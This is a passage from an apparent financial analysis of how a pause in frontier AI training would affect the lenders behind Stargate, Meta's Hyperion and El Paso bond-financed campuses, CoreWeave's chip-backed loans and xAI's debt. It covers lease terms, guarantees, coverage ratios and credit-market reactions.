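Some Stargate money may reach lenders without passing through Oracle. SoftBank owns most of SB Energy, a developer that OpenAI and Nvidia also back. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, reports that SB Energy has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. SB Energy needs $174 billion of capital to deliver what it has promised, and it had not completed any data centers by October 2026. Its plan to sell shares at a $50 billion valuation is on hold.

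Where OpenAI contracts directly with SB Energy, the developer's lenders depend on OpenAI's payments, with no hyperscaler in between. Those lenders would need to know whether SoftBank or anyone else guarantees the payments. Without a guarantee, a halt that left OpenAI unable to pay would affect them much sooner than it would affect the banks that lent to Vantage.

Most of the $174 billion is a forecast of money still to be raised, so it overstates what lenders stand to lose today. If OpenAI paused its expansion before SB Energy borrowed the money, lenders would lose the chance to make new loans. If it paused halfway through construction, they could be left with unfinished buildings that their customer no longer wanted.

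Lenders that finance SoftBank's purchases of OpenAI shares would depend on SoftBank's own assets, including the value of those shares, and would receive no rent from a campus. A pause could immediately reduce the value of the shares, even while OpenAI was still paying all its computing bills. SoftBank could then lose money both as an OpenAI shareholder and as the owner of a company that builds for OpenAI.

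### Public figures and confidential contracts

Outsiders can check Oracle's position fairly well because it publishes its accounts and its bonds and swaps have market prices. They know much less about the individual campuses, because the contracts are private and most of the reported loan amounts and bank names come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

| Payment | What outsiders can see | What they would need the contract to learn |
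|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Oracle | Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue, for all customers together | OpenAI's minimum payments, the end date and any right to leave early |
| Oracle to the developer | Oracle's total lease commitments | The rent, the guarantor and the conditions for delaying payment |
| Developer to the banks | The approximate size of the loan and the leading banks | The covenants, cash reserves, recourse and final repayment date |
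| Banks to investors who buy the debt | Occasional reports of prices | Who now holds the loan and who has insured it |

The most important missing facts for judging the effect of a pause are probably how long OpenAI must keep paying Oracle and how long Oracle must keep paying rent. Suppose OpenAI's contract for the Texas campus lasts five years and Oracle's lease lasts fifteen. With the interest rate and DSCR from the earlier example, the rent would be about $2.8 billion a year. If OpenAI stopped training in the second year but kept paying, Oracle and the banks would still be paid in full. If OpenAI did not renew after the fifth year, Oracle would owe another $28 billion over the remaining ten years for a campus without its main user. The banks would risk losses only if Oracle could not pay, or if Vantage needed to refinance when new lenders doubted Oracle's ability to pay.

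## Tenant exit in Meta's Hyperion and El Paso deals

Meta is building Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta trains its own models and will rent the whole campus, so there is no intermediary between it and the lenders, whereas Oracle is the intermediary between OpenAI and the banks at the Stargate campuses. Meta has guaranteed part of Hyperion's value in case it leaves. But its leases last only four years at a time, while the bonds that pay for the buildings run until 2049.

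### Who put up the money

Meta began building Hyperion alone in December 2024, according to lecture slides by Van Nieuwerburgh at Columbia Business School. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it had moved the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. Each partner pays its share of about $27 billion for the buildings, power, cooling and network connections, a total that excludes the chips.

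Blue Owl's share comes mostly from borrowed money. An SPV called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds, which S&P Global Ratings rated A+ (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, 2025). The bonds pay 6.58 percent interest, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates is about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's ordinary debt pays. Beignet repays the principal gradually, so it will not have to refinance the whole sum in 2049.

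Beignet probably owns a stake in the joint venture on Blue Owl's side, because Meta's announcement suggests that the bonds fund Blue Owl's part of the investment. Some accounts instead treat Beignet as the joint venture itself. Blue Owl's 80% share of the $27 billion is $21.6 billion, which is $5.7 billion less than the bonds raised. That difference would cover a little over three years of interest, at about $1.8 billion a year. Beignet probably needs it to pay bondholders until the rent begins in 2029.

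Published figures for Blue Owl's own investment range from $2.5 billion to $23 billion. The Real Deal (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley arranged $2.5 billion of equity alongside the debt, and Van Nieuwerburgh gives $2.5 billion as the price of the 80 percent stake. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* puts the price at $23 billion. According to Meta, Blue Owl's funds initially put about $7 billion in cash into the venture, and Meta took out about $3 billion.

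The $7 billion is the firmest figure, but part of it came from the bonds rather than Blue Owl's own money. The $2.5 billion is probably the equity. The $23 billion looks like Blue Owl's full share of the funding over several years, since Global Finance gives Meta's share as $5.76 billion, which makes the split 80 to 20. The $2.5 billion matters most to bondholders, because Blue Owl's investors would lose it before the bondholders lost anything. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that debt makes up about 90 percent of the project's value.

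### Four years of rent for twenty years of debt

At Hyperion, Meta has committed to one four-year lease on each property, starting in 2029, with options to renew for up to 20 years in all, according to its first-quarter filing (Meta 2026). Meta values its commitment under these initial leases at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Other sources describe a longer commitment. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta committed to five successive four-year leases, which would come to about $62 billion at the same rent. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advised on the financing, groups Hyperion with deals whose leases run to the bond's maturity.

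Four years of rent would repay little of the debt. If Beignet paid its bondholders in equal yearly installments from 2029 to 2049, each installment would be about $2.5 billion. By the end of the first leases in 2033, Beignet would have repaid $3.1 billion of principal and would still owe $24.2 billion.

The rent leaves little to spare even while Meta stays. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper that puts the cash available at $1.12 for every $1 due to bondholders, a DSCR of 1.12. The fall in cash that would use up the extra 12 cents is:

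1 − (1 ÷ 1.12) = 0.107, or about 11 percent

The imaginary 200-megawatt campus could lose 21 percent of its rent before it ran short. (Dividing Hyperion's $3.1 billion of rent by the $2.5 billion installment gives a higher ratio, 1.23, but that ignores expenses and Meta's own share of the venture's income.)

A ratio this low and leases this short would normally worry lenders. Clifford Chance explains that rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that a tenant is free to refuse, and that developers commonly ask for an initial term of 15 years. According to The Information, S&P's analysts considered the Hyperion deal fairly risky but thought Meta's backing reduced the risk. Lenders apparently agreed, as Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) describes a bidding war for the debt once Meta had offered its guarantee.

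### Leaving at a renewal date

If every building opens in 2029, Meta can leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. It can also keep some buildings and give up others. Van Nieuwerburgh describes what follows: the venture puts the vacated property up for sale, compares the price with a floor set in the contract, and collects any shortfall from Meta. Meta's filing uses the property's fair value in place of a sale price, but the calculation is otherwise the same:

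Meta's payment = floor − value of the property, or zero if the property is worth more than the floor

The floors for all the buildings total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. Meta has not published the schedule, and it owes the payment only if "certain other conditions are met", which it does not list.

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, when the floor has fallen to an assumed $25 billion and Beignet owes the $24.2 billion calculated above.

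| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Total available | Left after repaying the bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | Nothing | $27 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion | $0.8 billion |

The bondholders recover their money in all three cases because Meta bears the fall in value. They would lose money if the floor declined faster than the debt. For example, with a floor of $22 billion, they would be $2.2 billion short whenever the campus was worth less than $22 billion. MTS's compilation *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026) cites a report by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that the floor stays above the outstanding debt throughout. This is second-hand, but it is consistent with a guarantee that starts at $28 billion for bonds of $27.3 billion.

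It is also unclear who would receive the money. Meta would pay the joint venture, of which Blue Owl's side owns only 80 percent. A simple 80–20 split of $25 billion would give Beignet $20 billion, less than it would owe. The contracts probably put the bondholders ahead of Meta's own share, since S&P would hardly have rated the bonds so close to Meta's own rating otherwise. The offering document would show this, but according to MTS only large institutional buyers can read it, under a confidentiality agreement.

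The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation and the bonds run for about 20 years after opening, but this need not leave a gap in the lenders' protection. If Meta renews in 2045, it owes rent until 2049, when the last of the debt is due. If it leaves in 2045, it does so at the end of the sixteenth year, when the guarantee should still apply. Beignet would then owe about $8.5 billion on the level schedule.

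The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. Renewing for four more years would cost about $12.3 billion if the rent did not change. If the campus were worth $15 billion, leaving would cost $10 billion, so Meta would save $2.3 billion but lose the site. If the campus were worth only $5 billion, leaving would cost $20 billion, and Meta would spend less over those four years by renewing, even if it left the buildings empty. It could then leave in 2037, when the floor would be lower. Meta therefore has the least reason to leave when other tenants would pay the least for the buildings, as they might if several labs stopped at once.

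### Stopping before the campus opens

A halt to construction would be harder on bondholders than a halt to training. Meta's rent begins only when the buildings are complete, and its announcement describes the guarantee as covering years of operation. If Meta stopped building in 2027, neither the rent nor the guarantee would apply yet. Beignet would still owe about $1.8 billion of interest a year, and a delay of a year or more could use up whatever it had set aside to pay it.

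Meta has promised to pay for its share of the construction. It puts its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.99 billion, which includes $2.37 billion already invested, the $12.31 billion of rent and the guarantee of about $28 billion. The remaining $3.3 billion or so should be what it still has to contribute. That contribution helps to finish the campus, but it would not repay $27.3 billion of bonds if Meta abandoned the site.

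Meta has probably promised more than that. The closest evidence is from its El Paso campus, which uses the same structure. S&P, quoted in The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026), cites a "substantial level of risk transfer to Meta during the construction and operations phases". Clifford Chance says rating agencies mark bonds down when a building might not be finished, yet S&P rated the Hyperion bonds only one notch below Meta. This evidence suggests that Meta would have to complete the campus or compensate the lenders, but it doesn't show what would trigger a payment or whether the payment would cover the whole debt.

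A safety pause would not have to stop construction. Meta could halt frontier training in 2027, let the building work continue, and decide in 2029 how to use the space.

### Why Meta does not report the debt

Meta's accounts do not show Beignet's bonds or the guarantee as debt. The bonds are absent because Meta does not consolidate the venture, meaning it does not add the venture's assets and debts to its own. Under US rules, that decision depended on whether Meta had the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's results. Meta concluded that these would be finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it did not control those decisions. It does manage the construction and will manage the property.

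EY, Meta's auditor, accepted this conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a formal notice that part of an audit required especially difficult judgment. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) quotes EY as calling the assessment "especially challenging" and warns other companies that a different auditor might reach the opposite conclusion in a similar case.

IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains that a tenant counts a renewal period only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and records a guarantee only when a payment is "probable". Meta says it does not expect to pay on the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta must eventually either renew or pay, so one of the two liabilities is certain to arise. This is slightly overstated, because Meta would owe nothing if it left when the campus was worth more than the floor. But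 he is right that Meta could not avoid both costs if the campus lost much of its value.

Moody's made a similar objection in February 2026. Its analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction", and the agency said it might add such obligations to a company's debt when setting its rating. S&P, by contrast, added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraiser had valued the campus well above the floor. That appraisal would be less reassuring after an industry-wide halt because fewer companies would be bidding for data centers.

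Meta owes the same rent and guarantee however it reports them. The accounting matters to bondholders because an exit could suddenly require Meta to pay up to $28 billion under an unrecorded guarantee. That is almost half of the $58.75 billion of long-term debt Meta reported at the end of March 2026.

### The El Paso copy and the linked ratings

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a second venture that follows the same pattern, this time with BlackRock, for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. The borrower is Sopaipilla Investor, an SPV that BlackRock owns, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026).

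| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Majority owner | Blue Owl funds, 80% | BlackRock funds, 80% |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Borrower | Beignet | Sopaipilla |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion, due 2049 | $12.5 billion, due 2048 |
| Partner's first cash payment | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Equity raised alongside the bonds | $2.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
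| Expected opening | 2029 | 2028 |
| Leases | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Four years, renewable up to 20 |
| Initial guarantee | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| S&P's initial rating | A+ | A+ (preliminary) |

BlackRock's first payment in the El Paso deal was $4.9 billion, but The DESK reports that Sopaipilla expected to raise only $1.3 billion of equity, so most of the cash must have come from bonds or other borrowing. The same is probably true of Blue Owl's $7 billion, which would help explain the confusion over Blue Owl's equity.

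*Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (Capacity, 2026) reports that investors sought yields above 7 percent on the El Paso debt, compared with 6.58 percent for the earlier Hyperion deal. Capacity attributes the rise to the volume of similar debt on the market and investors' closer attention to each project's risks, and it saw no decline in Meta's own credit at the time.

On October 30, 2026, S&P kept Meta's rating at AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta's AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026). S&P could lower the rating within about two years. It changed the outlook because it expected Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027 and thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook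 over AI spending concerns* (2026).

Schmedders points out that S&P also turned negative on Beignet and Sopaipilla. This didn't require any problem in Louisiana or Texas, because S&P rates each SPV's bonds one notch below Meta. A cut to A+ for Meta would probably bring both down to A. An investor who bought both bonds to spread the risk would in effect still be lending to one borrower, even though the buildings are in different states.

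### A halt to training at Meta

If Meta stopped training frontier models after the campuses opened, it would still owe rent until the next renewal date. It could easily pay from advertising, which brought in $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Hyperion's yearly rent equals about five days of that advertising revenue.

Meta might then decline to renew. In the most extreme case, it would leave both campuses, both would prove worthless, and it would owe up to $41 billion under the initial guarantees. Meta held about $81 billion of cash and securities at the end of March 2026, enough to cover this, but it had also signed $183 billion of leases that had not yet started and $238 billion of other commitments. By the third quarter, its free cash flow was slightly negative. The bondholders would have no claim on Meta's cash ahead of its other creditors.

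A halt could also strengthen Meta's credit, at least for a while. S&P's main concern was heavy spending with uncertain returns, and if Meta stopped training, it could cancel chip orders it was not yet bound to pay for. The benefit would be smaller if the halt also held back the AI systems that improve Meta's advertising. Investors might also decide that Meta had built far more capacity than it needed, and bondholders who then sold could take a loss even if every payment arrived on time. Pimco, the largest buyer of the Hyperion bonds, had already sold about half of its holding by late October.

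The greater danger to bondholders is a collapse in Meta's advertising business, because the rent and the guarantee would become doubtful at the same time. Hyperion's bondholders could not turn to a second company for payment. A halt to training would not by itself cause such a collapse, so a default on either set of bonds seems unlikely once the buildings are open. Before then, the risk of default would depend more on whether Meta kept building than on whether it kept training.

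## CoreWeave's debt and its dependence on a few customers

CoreWeave, a neocloud, has no second business to support it if its customers stop paying. Meta, by comparison, could stop training and still pay its rent from advertising. Some of CoreWeave's customers are frontier labs, so a lab's missed payment could affect CoreWeave's lenders directly, with no hyperscaler in between to absorb the loss.

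### The accounts after the third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter, 168 percent more than a year earlier, according to the company's results statement, cited in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). Operating income was $207 million, about a quarter of the $846 million it owed in interest. The first-quarter figures below come from CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The second-quarter debt figures come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and the other second-quarter figures come from Fortune (2026).

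| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest cost | $0.54 billion | $0.64 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Net loss | $0.74 billion | $0.63 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $24.9 billion | $35.6 billion | $46.9 billion |
| Contracted future revenue (backlog) | $98.8 billion | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

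Interest fell slightly as a share of revenue, from 26 percent to 23 percent. It will probably rise in the fourth quarter, because CoreWeave added $11.3 billion of debt during the third and had not yet paid a full quarter's interest on it. At an assumed average rate of 8 percent, $46.9 billion of debt costs about $940 million a quarter.

The backlog is 2.8 times the debt, but lenders cannot count on all of that revenue. CoreWeave must first buy many of the chips it has promised, and then pay for power and rent. At the end of March, it owed $17 billion on leases that had begun and $40.7 billion on leases that had not. A separate lease on a 525-megawatt site adds at least $18.7 billion, which brings its lease commitments to more than $76 billion.

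The leases also last longer than the customer contracts. CoreWeave expected to earn three-quarters of its March backlog within four years and the rest within seven, while some of its leases run for sixteen years. To pay the later rent, it will need customers that have not yet signed. A lab that paused and then let its contract lapse could therefore hurt the landlords' lenders too, even if it had paid every fee it owed.

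Most of CoreWeave's debt comes due much sooner than Meta's Hyperion bonds, which run until 2049. CoreWeave had borrowed $25.1 billion by the end of March and had to repay $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2027. Chips lose value quickly, so companies that lend against them want to be repaid soon.

### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave buys many of its chips with delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which it numbers in sequence. Lenders promise a maximum amount, and the borrower takes the money in stages as equipment arrives, then repays it on a fixed schedule.

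After signing a customer contract, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary, assigns the contract to it, and has it borrow the money for the chips. Once the chips are running, the customer's fees go into accounts that the lenders control. Typically, this money covers running costs first, then interest and principal, and then any shortfall in the reserve. Whatever remains goes to CoreWeave.

Under the fourth loan, DDTL 4.0, a subsidiary called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII can borrow up to $8.5 billion until June 2027. It generally starts repaying principal monthly after that date, though late delivery at a site can bring the first payment forward, and it must repay the loan in full by March 2032. The amount it can draw depends on the cost of the chips and the projected debt service coverage ratio (DSCR). The subsidiary must also hold enough cash to cover about three months of loan payments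 and running costs.

The lenders have a first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly everything it owns. If the subsidiary defaults, they can take both the chips and the customer contract. The contract is usually worth more to them than the chips, because a customer that has promised to pay for five years owes the money even if newer chips have made the old ones unattractive.

This arrangement still works well if a lab stops training but keeps paying. CoreWeave earned 98 percent of its first-quarter revenue from customers with committed contracts, so its income depends very little on how much those customers use the chips. Late delivery is a separate risk. If CoreWeave misses its delivery dates, customers may be entitled to credits, and the fees that repay the loan start later.

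### Cheaper loans for stronger customers

The rate on these loans has fallen by more than half since the first one. The table gives effective rates, which include fees, as of March 2026.

| Loan | Customer | Maximum size | Rating | Effective rate | Recourse to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (2024), led by Blackstone and Magnetar | – | $7.5 billion | – | 11% | Apparently yes |
| 3.0 (2025) | OpenAI | $2.6 billion | – | 9% | Apparently yes |
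| 4.0 (March 2026) | Reportedly Meta | $8.5 billion | A3 and A (low) | 7% | No, with narrow exceptions |
| 5.0 (May 2026) | – | $3.1 billion | – | – | – |
| 5.5 (third quarter of 2026) | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies | $2.6 billion | – | – | – |

The first loan, DDTL 1.0, had an effective rate of 15 percent. The loans before DDTL 4.0 are apparently recourse loans. This is an inference from the March filing, which labels 4.0 as non-recourse but does not label the older loans that way. The older loans, including 1.0 and an additional loan called 2.1, had $10.6 billion outstanding at the time.

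CoreWeave said it would use its DDTL 3.0 loan to deliver services to OpenAI. That loan costs 4 percentage points more than SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, according to CoreWeave (2025). The floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0, which is reportedly backed by Meta, costs 2.25 points more than SOFR. On $8.5 billion, the 1.75-point difference would save about $150 million a year.

The cheaper loan gives its lenders almost no claim on CoreWeave itself, so they evidently value a strong customer's contract more than CoreWeave's guarantee. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) describes 4.0 as the first investment-grade loan secured on this kind of computing equipment and its customer contract. Neither the law firm's announcement nor the March filing names the customer, but the rating would make sense for Meta, which S&P rates AA-. If Meta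 is the customer, a halt at OpenAI or Anthropic would pose little risk to these lenders.

According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), DDTL 5.0 was the first loan of its type that banks syndicated publicly, and investors can trade it afterwards. Opening the loan to more investors helps CoreWeave raise money, but it could make it harder to negotiate more time to pay during a pause. Instead of a handful of private lenders, CoreWeave might have to deal with dozens of holders, some of whom bought the loan at a discount and would gain from early repayment. The outcome would then depend largely on the default clauses in the loan agreement.

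Lenders on CoreWeave's newest loan, DDTL 5.5, took a risk that earlier lenders avoided. CoreWeave says the customer contracts behind its previous loans lasted until the debt was due, but those behind the new loan average only three years, while the loan lasts about five. If the subsidiary repaid the $2.6 billion in equal yearly installments at an assumed 9 percent interest, it would still owe about $1.2 billion when the average contract ended. It would need to rent out three-year-old chips to repay the rest.

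CoreWeave presents the longer maturity as a sign that lenders are confident in demand for chips, and current prices partly support that confidence. Fortune reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. The lenders are betting that older chips will still rent at such prices in about 2029. If several labs halted shortly before then, the lenders could be left with chips coming off contract just as other companies were giving up similar ones.

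### Revenue today and revenue under contract

Microsoft accounted for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest customer accounted for 45 percent and the second largest for 20 percent. CoreWeave identifies them only as Customer A and Customer B, but Customer A is very probably Microsoft.

A year earlier, the largest customer's share was 72 percent. If it was the same company both times, its payments grew from about $710 million to $935 million a quarter, and its share fell because other customers' payments grew faster, from about $275 million to $1.14 billion. CoreWeave has become less dependent on one customer by adding others, but it could still lose a great deal of income if the original customer left.

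The backlog has a different mix of customers because it measures what they have promised to pay in future. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for about 85 percent of it. By September, none accounted for more than about 35 percent, according to a machine-written summary in BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. OpenAI and Meta had placed large orders by then, and Anthropic has since become a customer.

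CoreWeave's backlog has more than doubled since that call, so the 35 percent figure is out of date. The contracts that CoreWeave announced in 2025 were worth up to $22.4 billion for OpenAI and $14.2 billion for Meta, or at most about 17 percent and 11 percent of the $132.5 billion backlog. Either customer's share could be higher if it has ordered more since.

CoreWeave depends on OpenAI beyond their direct contracts, because Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models and has rented outside capacity partly for that purpose. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its contracted future commercial revenue. If OpenAI also accounted for 45 percent of what Microsoft rents from CoreWeave, OpenAI would indirectly account for about 20 percent of CoreWeave's first-quarter revenue (45 percent of Microsoft's 45 percent share). This is only an illustration, because Microsoft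 does not publish who uses the CoreWeave chips.

The indirect share is much safer for lenders in the short run. If OpenAI cut its use of Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would still owe CoreWeave its contracted fees and could easily pay them. The risk would come when those contracts expired, because Microsoft might not renew them if it no longer needed the space. On OpenAI's own contracts, CoreWeave would lose income as soon as OpenAI could not pay.

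### One lab stops paying

Suppose a neocloud has five identical subsidiaries, each with a single customer, and one of those customers is a frontier lab. Each subsidiary bought $3.0 billion of chips, borrowing $2.4 billion at 9 percent to be repaid in equal installments over five years. The parent sold $4.0 billion of unsecured bonds at 10 percent to cover the remaining $600 million per subsidiary, or $3.0 billion in total, and its own expenses.

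Each subsidiary's yearly budget is:

$1,000 million of fees − $250 million of running costs − $617 million of loan payments = $133 million for the parent

The debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) is 750 ÷ 617, or 1.22. The five subsidiaries together send the parent $665 million a year, and the parent owes its bondholders $400 million of interest.

Now suppose the lab stops paying altogether. A halt to training would not excuse it from its fees, so it must have run out of money or be disputing the contract. The subsidiary needs $867 million a year for its loan and running costs and has no income. A three-month reserve of $217 million delays the problem by three months. After that, the result depends on whether the parent guaranteed the loan. (The example assumes that running costs stay the same, although idle chips would use less power.)

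| After the reserve runs out | Cash for the parent each year | Bond interest | Left over or short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab had kept paying | $665 million | $400 million | $265 million left |
| The lab stops, and the loan is non-recourse | $532 million | $400 million | $132 million left |
| The lab stops, and the parent guaranteed the loan | −$335 million | $400 million | $735 million short |
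| As above, but another customer rents the chips for 70 percent of the old fee | $365 million | $400 million | $35 million short |

With a non-recourse loan, the lenders take the subsidiary, and the parent loses its investment in the chips and $133 million a year, but the bondholders still receive their interest. With a guarantee, the parent must cover the subsidiary's whole shortfall with money from the other four subsidiaries, and the bondholders may go unpaid. The lenders could also demand the full balance of the loan at once, which would increase the shortfall. To keep paying the bondholders in full, the neocloud would need to rent out the chips for at least 74 percent of the old fee.

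CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders are in a weak position even when nothing has gone wrong, because each subsidiary's lenders collect first from its fees and have first claim on its chips. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds and convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) total more than $17 billion.

CoreWeave could probably absorb one failed loan. DDTL 3.0 can grow to $2.6 billion, and CoreWeave had $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June, according to the newsletter longyield. It could have repaid the entire loan, although it would then have had less to spend on chips for other customers. But OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave are far larger than that loan, and several subsidiaries might lose income at the same time. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity might replace some of that income.

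At the end of June, lenders had recourse to the parent for about $31.4 billion of CoreWeave's debt, including the parent's own bonds, and no recourse to it for about $3.7 billion. If CoreWeave takes out more loans like 4.0, a lab's failure will do less damage to the parent, and lenders to the CoreWeave subsidiary serving that lab will bear more of the loss.

### The October sell-off

Investors grew much more worried about CoreWeave in October 2026. On October 14, its bonds fell for a second day, their yields passed 15 percent, and its shares lost about 15.5 percent, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). CoreWeave had sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent. The average yield on junk bonds (rated below investment grade) was 8.41 percent that week, according to *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (EconoTimes,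 2026).

A day later, some of the bonds traded at about 75 cents on the dollar, and insuring the company's debt for five years cost 11 to 12 percent of the insured amount each year. Both figures come from a market blog post, *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (Mark, 2026). MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) is consistent with them. It reports that the bonds had fallen steeply since April and that the cost of insurance rose during October.

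With the shortcut used earlier for Oracle, an insurance price of 11.5 percent implies a 19 percent chance of default each year, or about 65 percent over five years, compared with 28 percent for Oracle. CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders might lose more than the 60 percent that the shortcut assumes, because the chip lenders are repaid first. If they lost 80 percent, the implied five-year chance would be about 54 percent. As with Oracle, both estimates probably overstate the danger, but investors plainly considered a default possible.

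A single cause is hard to find. Phillips and Peck mention several days of falling prices for AI-related shares and a high inflation reading that morning, which briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30 percent. An analyst told them that investors disliked risky debt that would need refinancing at very high rates. Intrator told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally" when a company is building something new.

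This happened without any lab missing a payment. A pause announced that same week could have made it much harder for CoreWeave to borrow, even if the lab had promised to pay every fee in full.

### Turning to customers for money

In November, after investors had marked down CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 "at current yields". CoreWeave could therefore still issue more if yields fall, and Dina reports that Agrawal projected up to $5 billion of new parent-level debt over the period.

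CoreWeave will instead borrow against customer contracts. It was planning a new investment-grade loan in November, and the yield discussed in early talks was 7 to 7.5 percent. Borrowing $5 billion at 7.25 percent costs about $363 million a year in interest, compared with $750 million at 15 percent.

This helps existing bondholders because the company pays less interest and adds fewer claims that rank equally with theirs. But the new loans pledge more of its chips and fees to other lenders, so the bondholders depend even more on what the subsidiaries have left after paying those lenders.

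*CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave expects most of the capital it needs for 2027 to come from customers' advance payments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. The company expected about $9 billion of advance payments and deposits in the three months after its results. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was about minus $7.5 billion, even with $2.1 billion of customer advances, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

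Advance payments protect CoreWeave if a customer later runs out of money, because CoreWeave already holds part of the fee. They also make it more dependent on new orders. If several labs stopped making new computing commitments, CoreWeave would lose both the deposits on new orders and its cheapest alternative, loans against signed contracts. It could cut its chip purchases, but it would still owe rent on the buildings it had leased to house the chips. A halt to new orders could therefore be more dangerous for CoreWeave than a halt to training by customers that keep paying.

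## Borrowing by the labs themselves and their means to keep paying

CoreWeave's lenders, and the banks behind Oracle's Stargate leases, depend partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep paying for computing. Both labs have borrowed little in their own names compared with the computing they have promised to buy. Unlike a loan, a computing contract gives the lab no cash at the start, but it obliges the lab to pay for capacity as the supplier delivers it, often for many years.

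A paused lab might find a contract easier to renegotiate than a loan. A cloud company may accept less than the full fee because it can take back the idle chips and rent them to someone else, while a bank that forgives part of a loan gets nothing in exchange. But the contracts are so large that even a small shortfall matters. Five percent of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is about $45 billion, three times its bank credit line.

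### xAI's debt after the merger with SpaceX

Unlike those two, xAI borrowed heavily to run its own data centers. When it took over the social network X in March 2025, it inherited about $12 billion of debt, by Elon Musk's figures. A few months later, Morgan Stanley arranged another $5 billion of secured notes and loans, with the fixed-rate part paying 12.5 percent. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that an SPV would raise about $20 billion to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. Up to $12.5 billion of that would be debt secured on the chips.

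SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. *SpaceX IPO Windfall Already Earmarked As $20 Billion Bridge Loan Looms* (Scott, 2026) reports that by June SpaceX had a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace. The loan was slightly larger than the $17 billion of debt from X and xAI and probably replaced most of it, since a company with SpaceX's credit had little reason to keep paying 12.5 percent. The merger would not by itself have cancelled the chip lease. The tenant now had a much stronger parent, but the SPV's lenders could claim against SpaceX only if it guaranteed the rent.

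SpaceX has since raised far more. It sold $75 billion of shares on June 12 and within days began its first investment-grade bond sale, for at least $20 billion (Dina 2026, *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale*). In October, Musk said SpaceX had closed a further $40 billion of debt to buy chips arriving in 2027. Most of that debt is callable, meaning SpaceX can repay it early (Stanciuc 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*).

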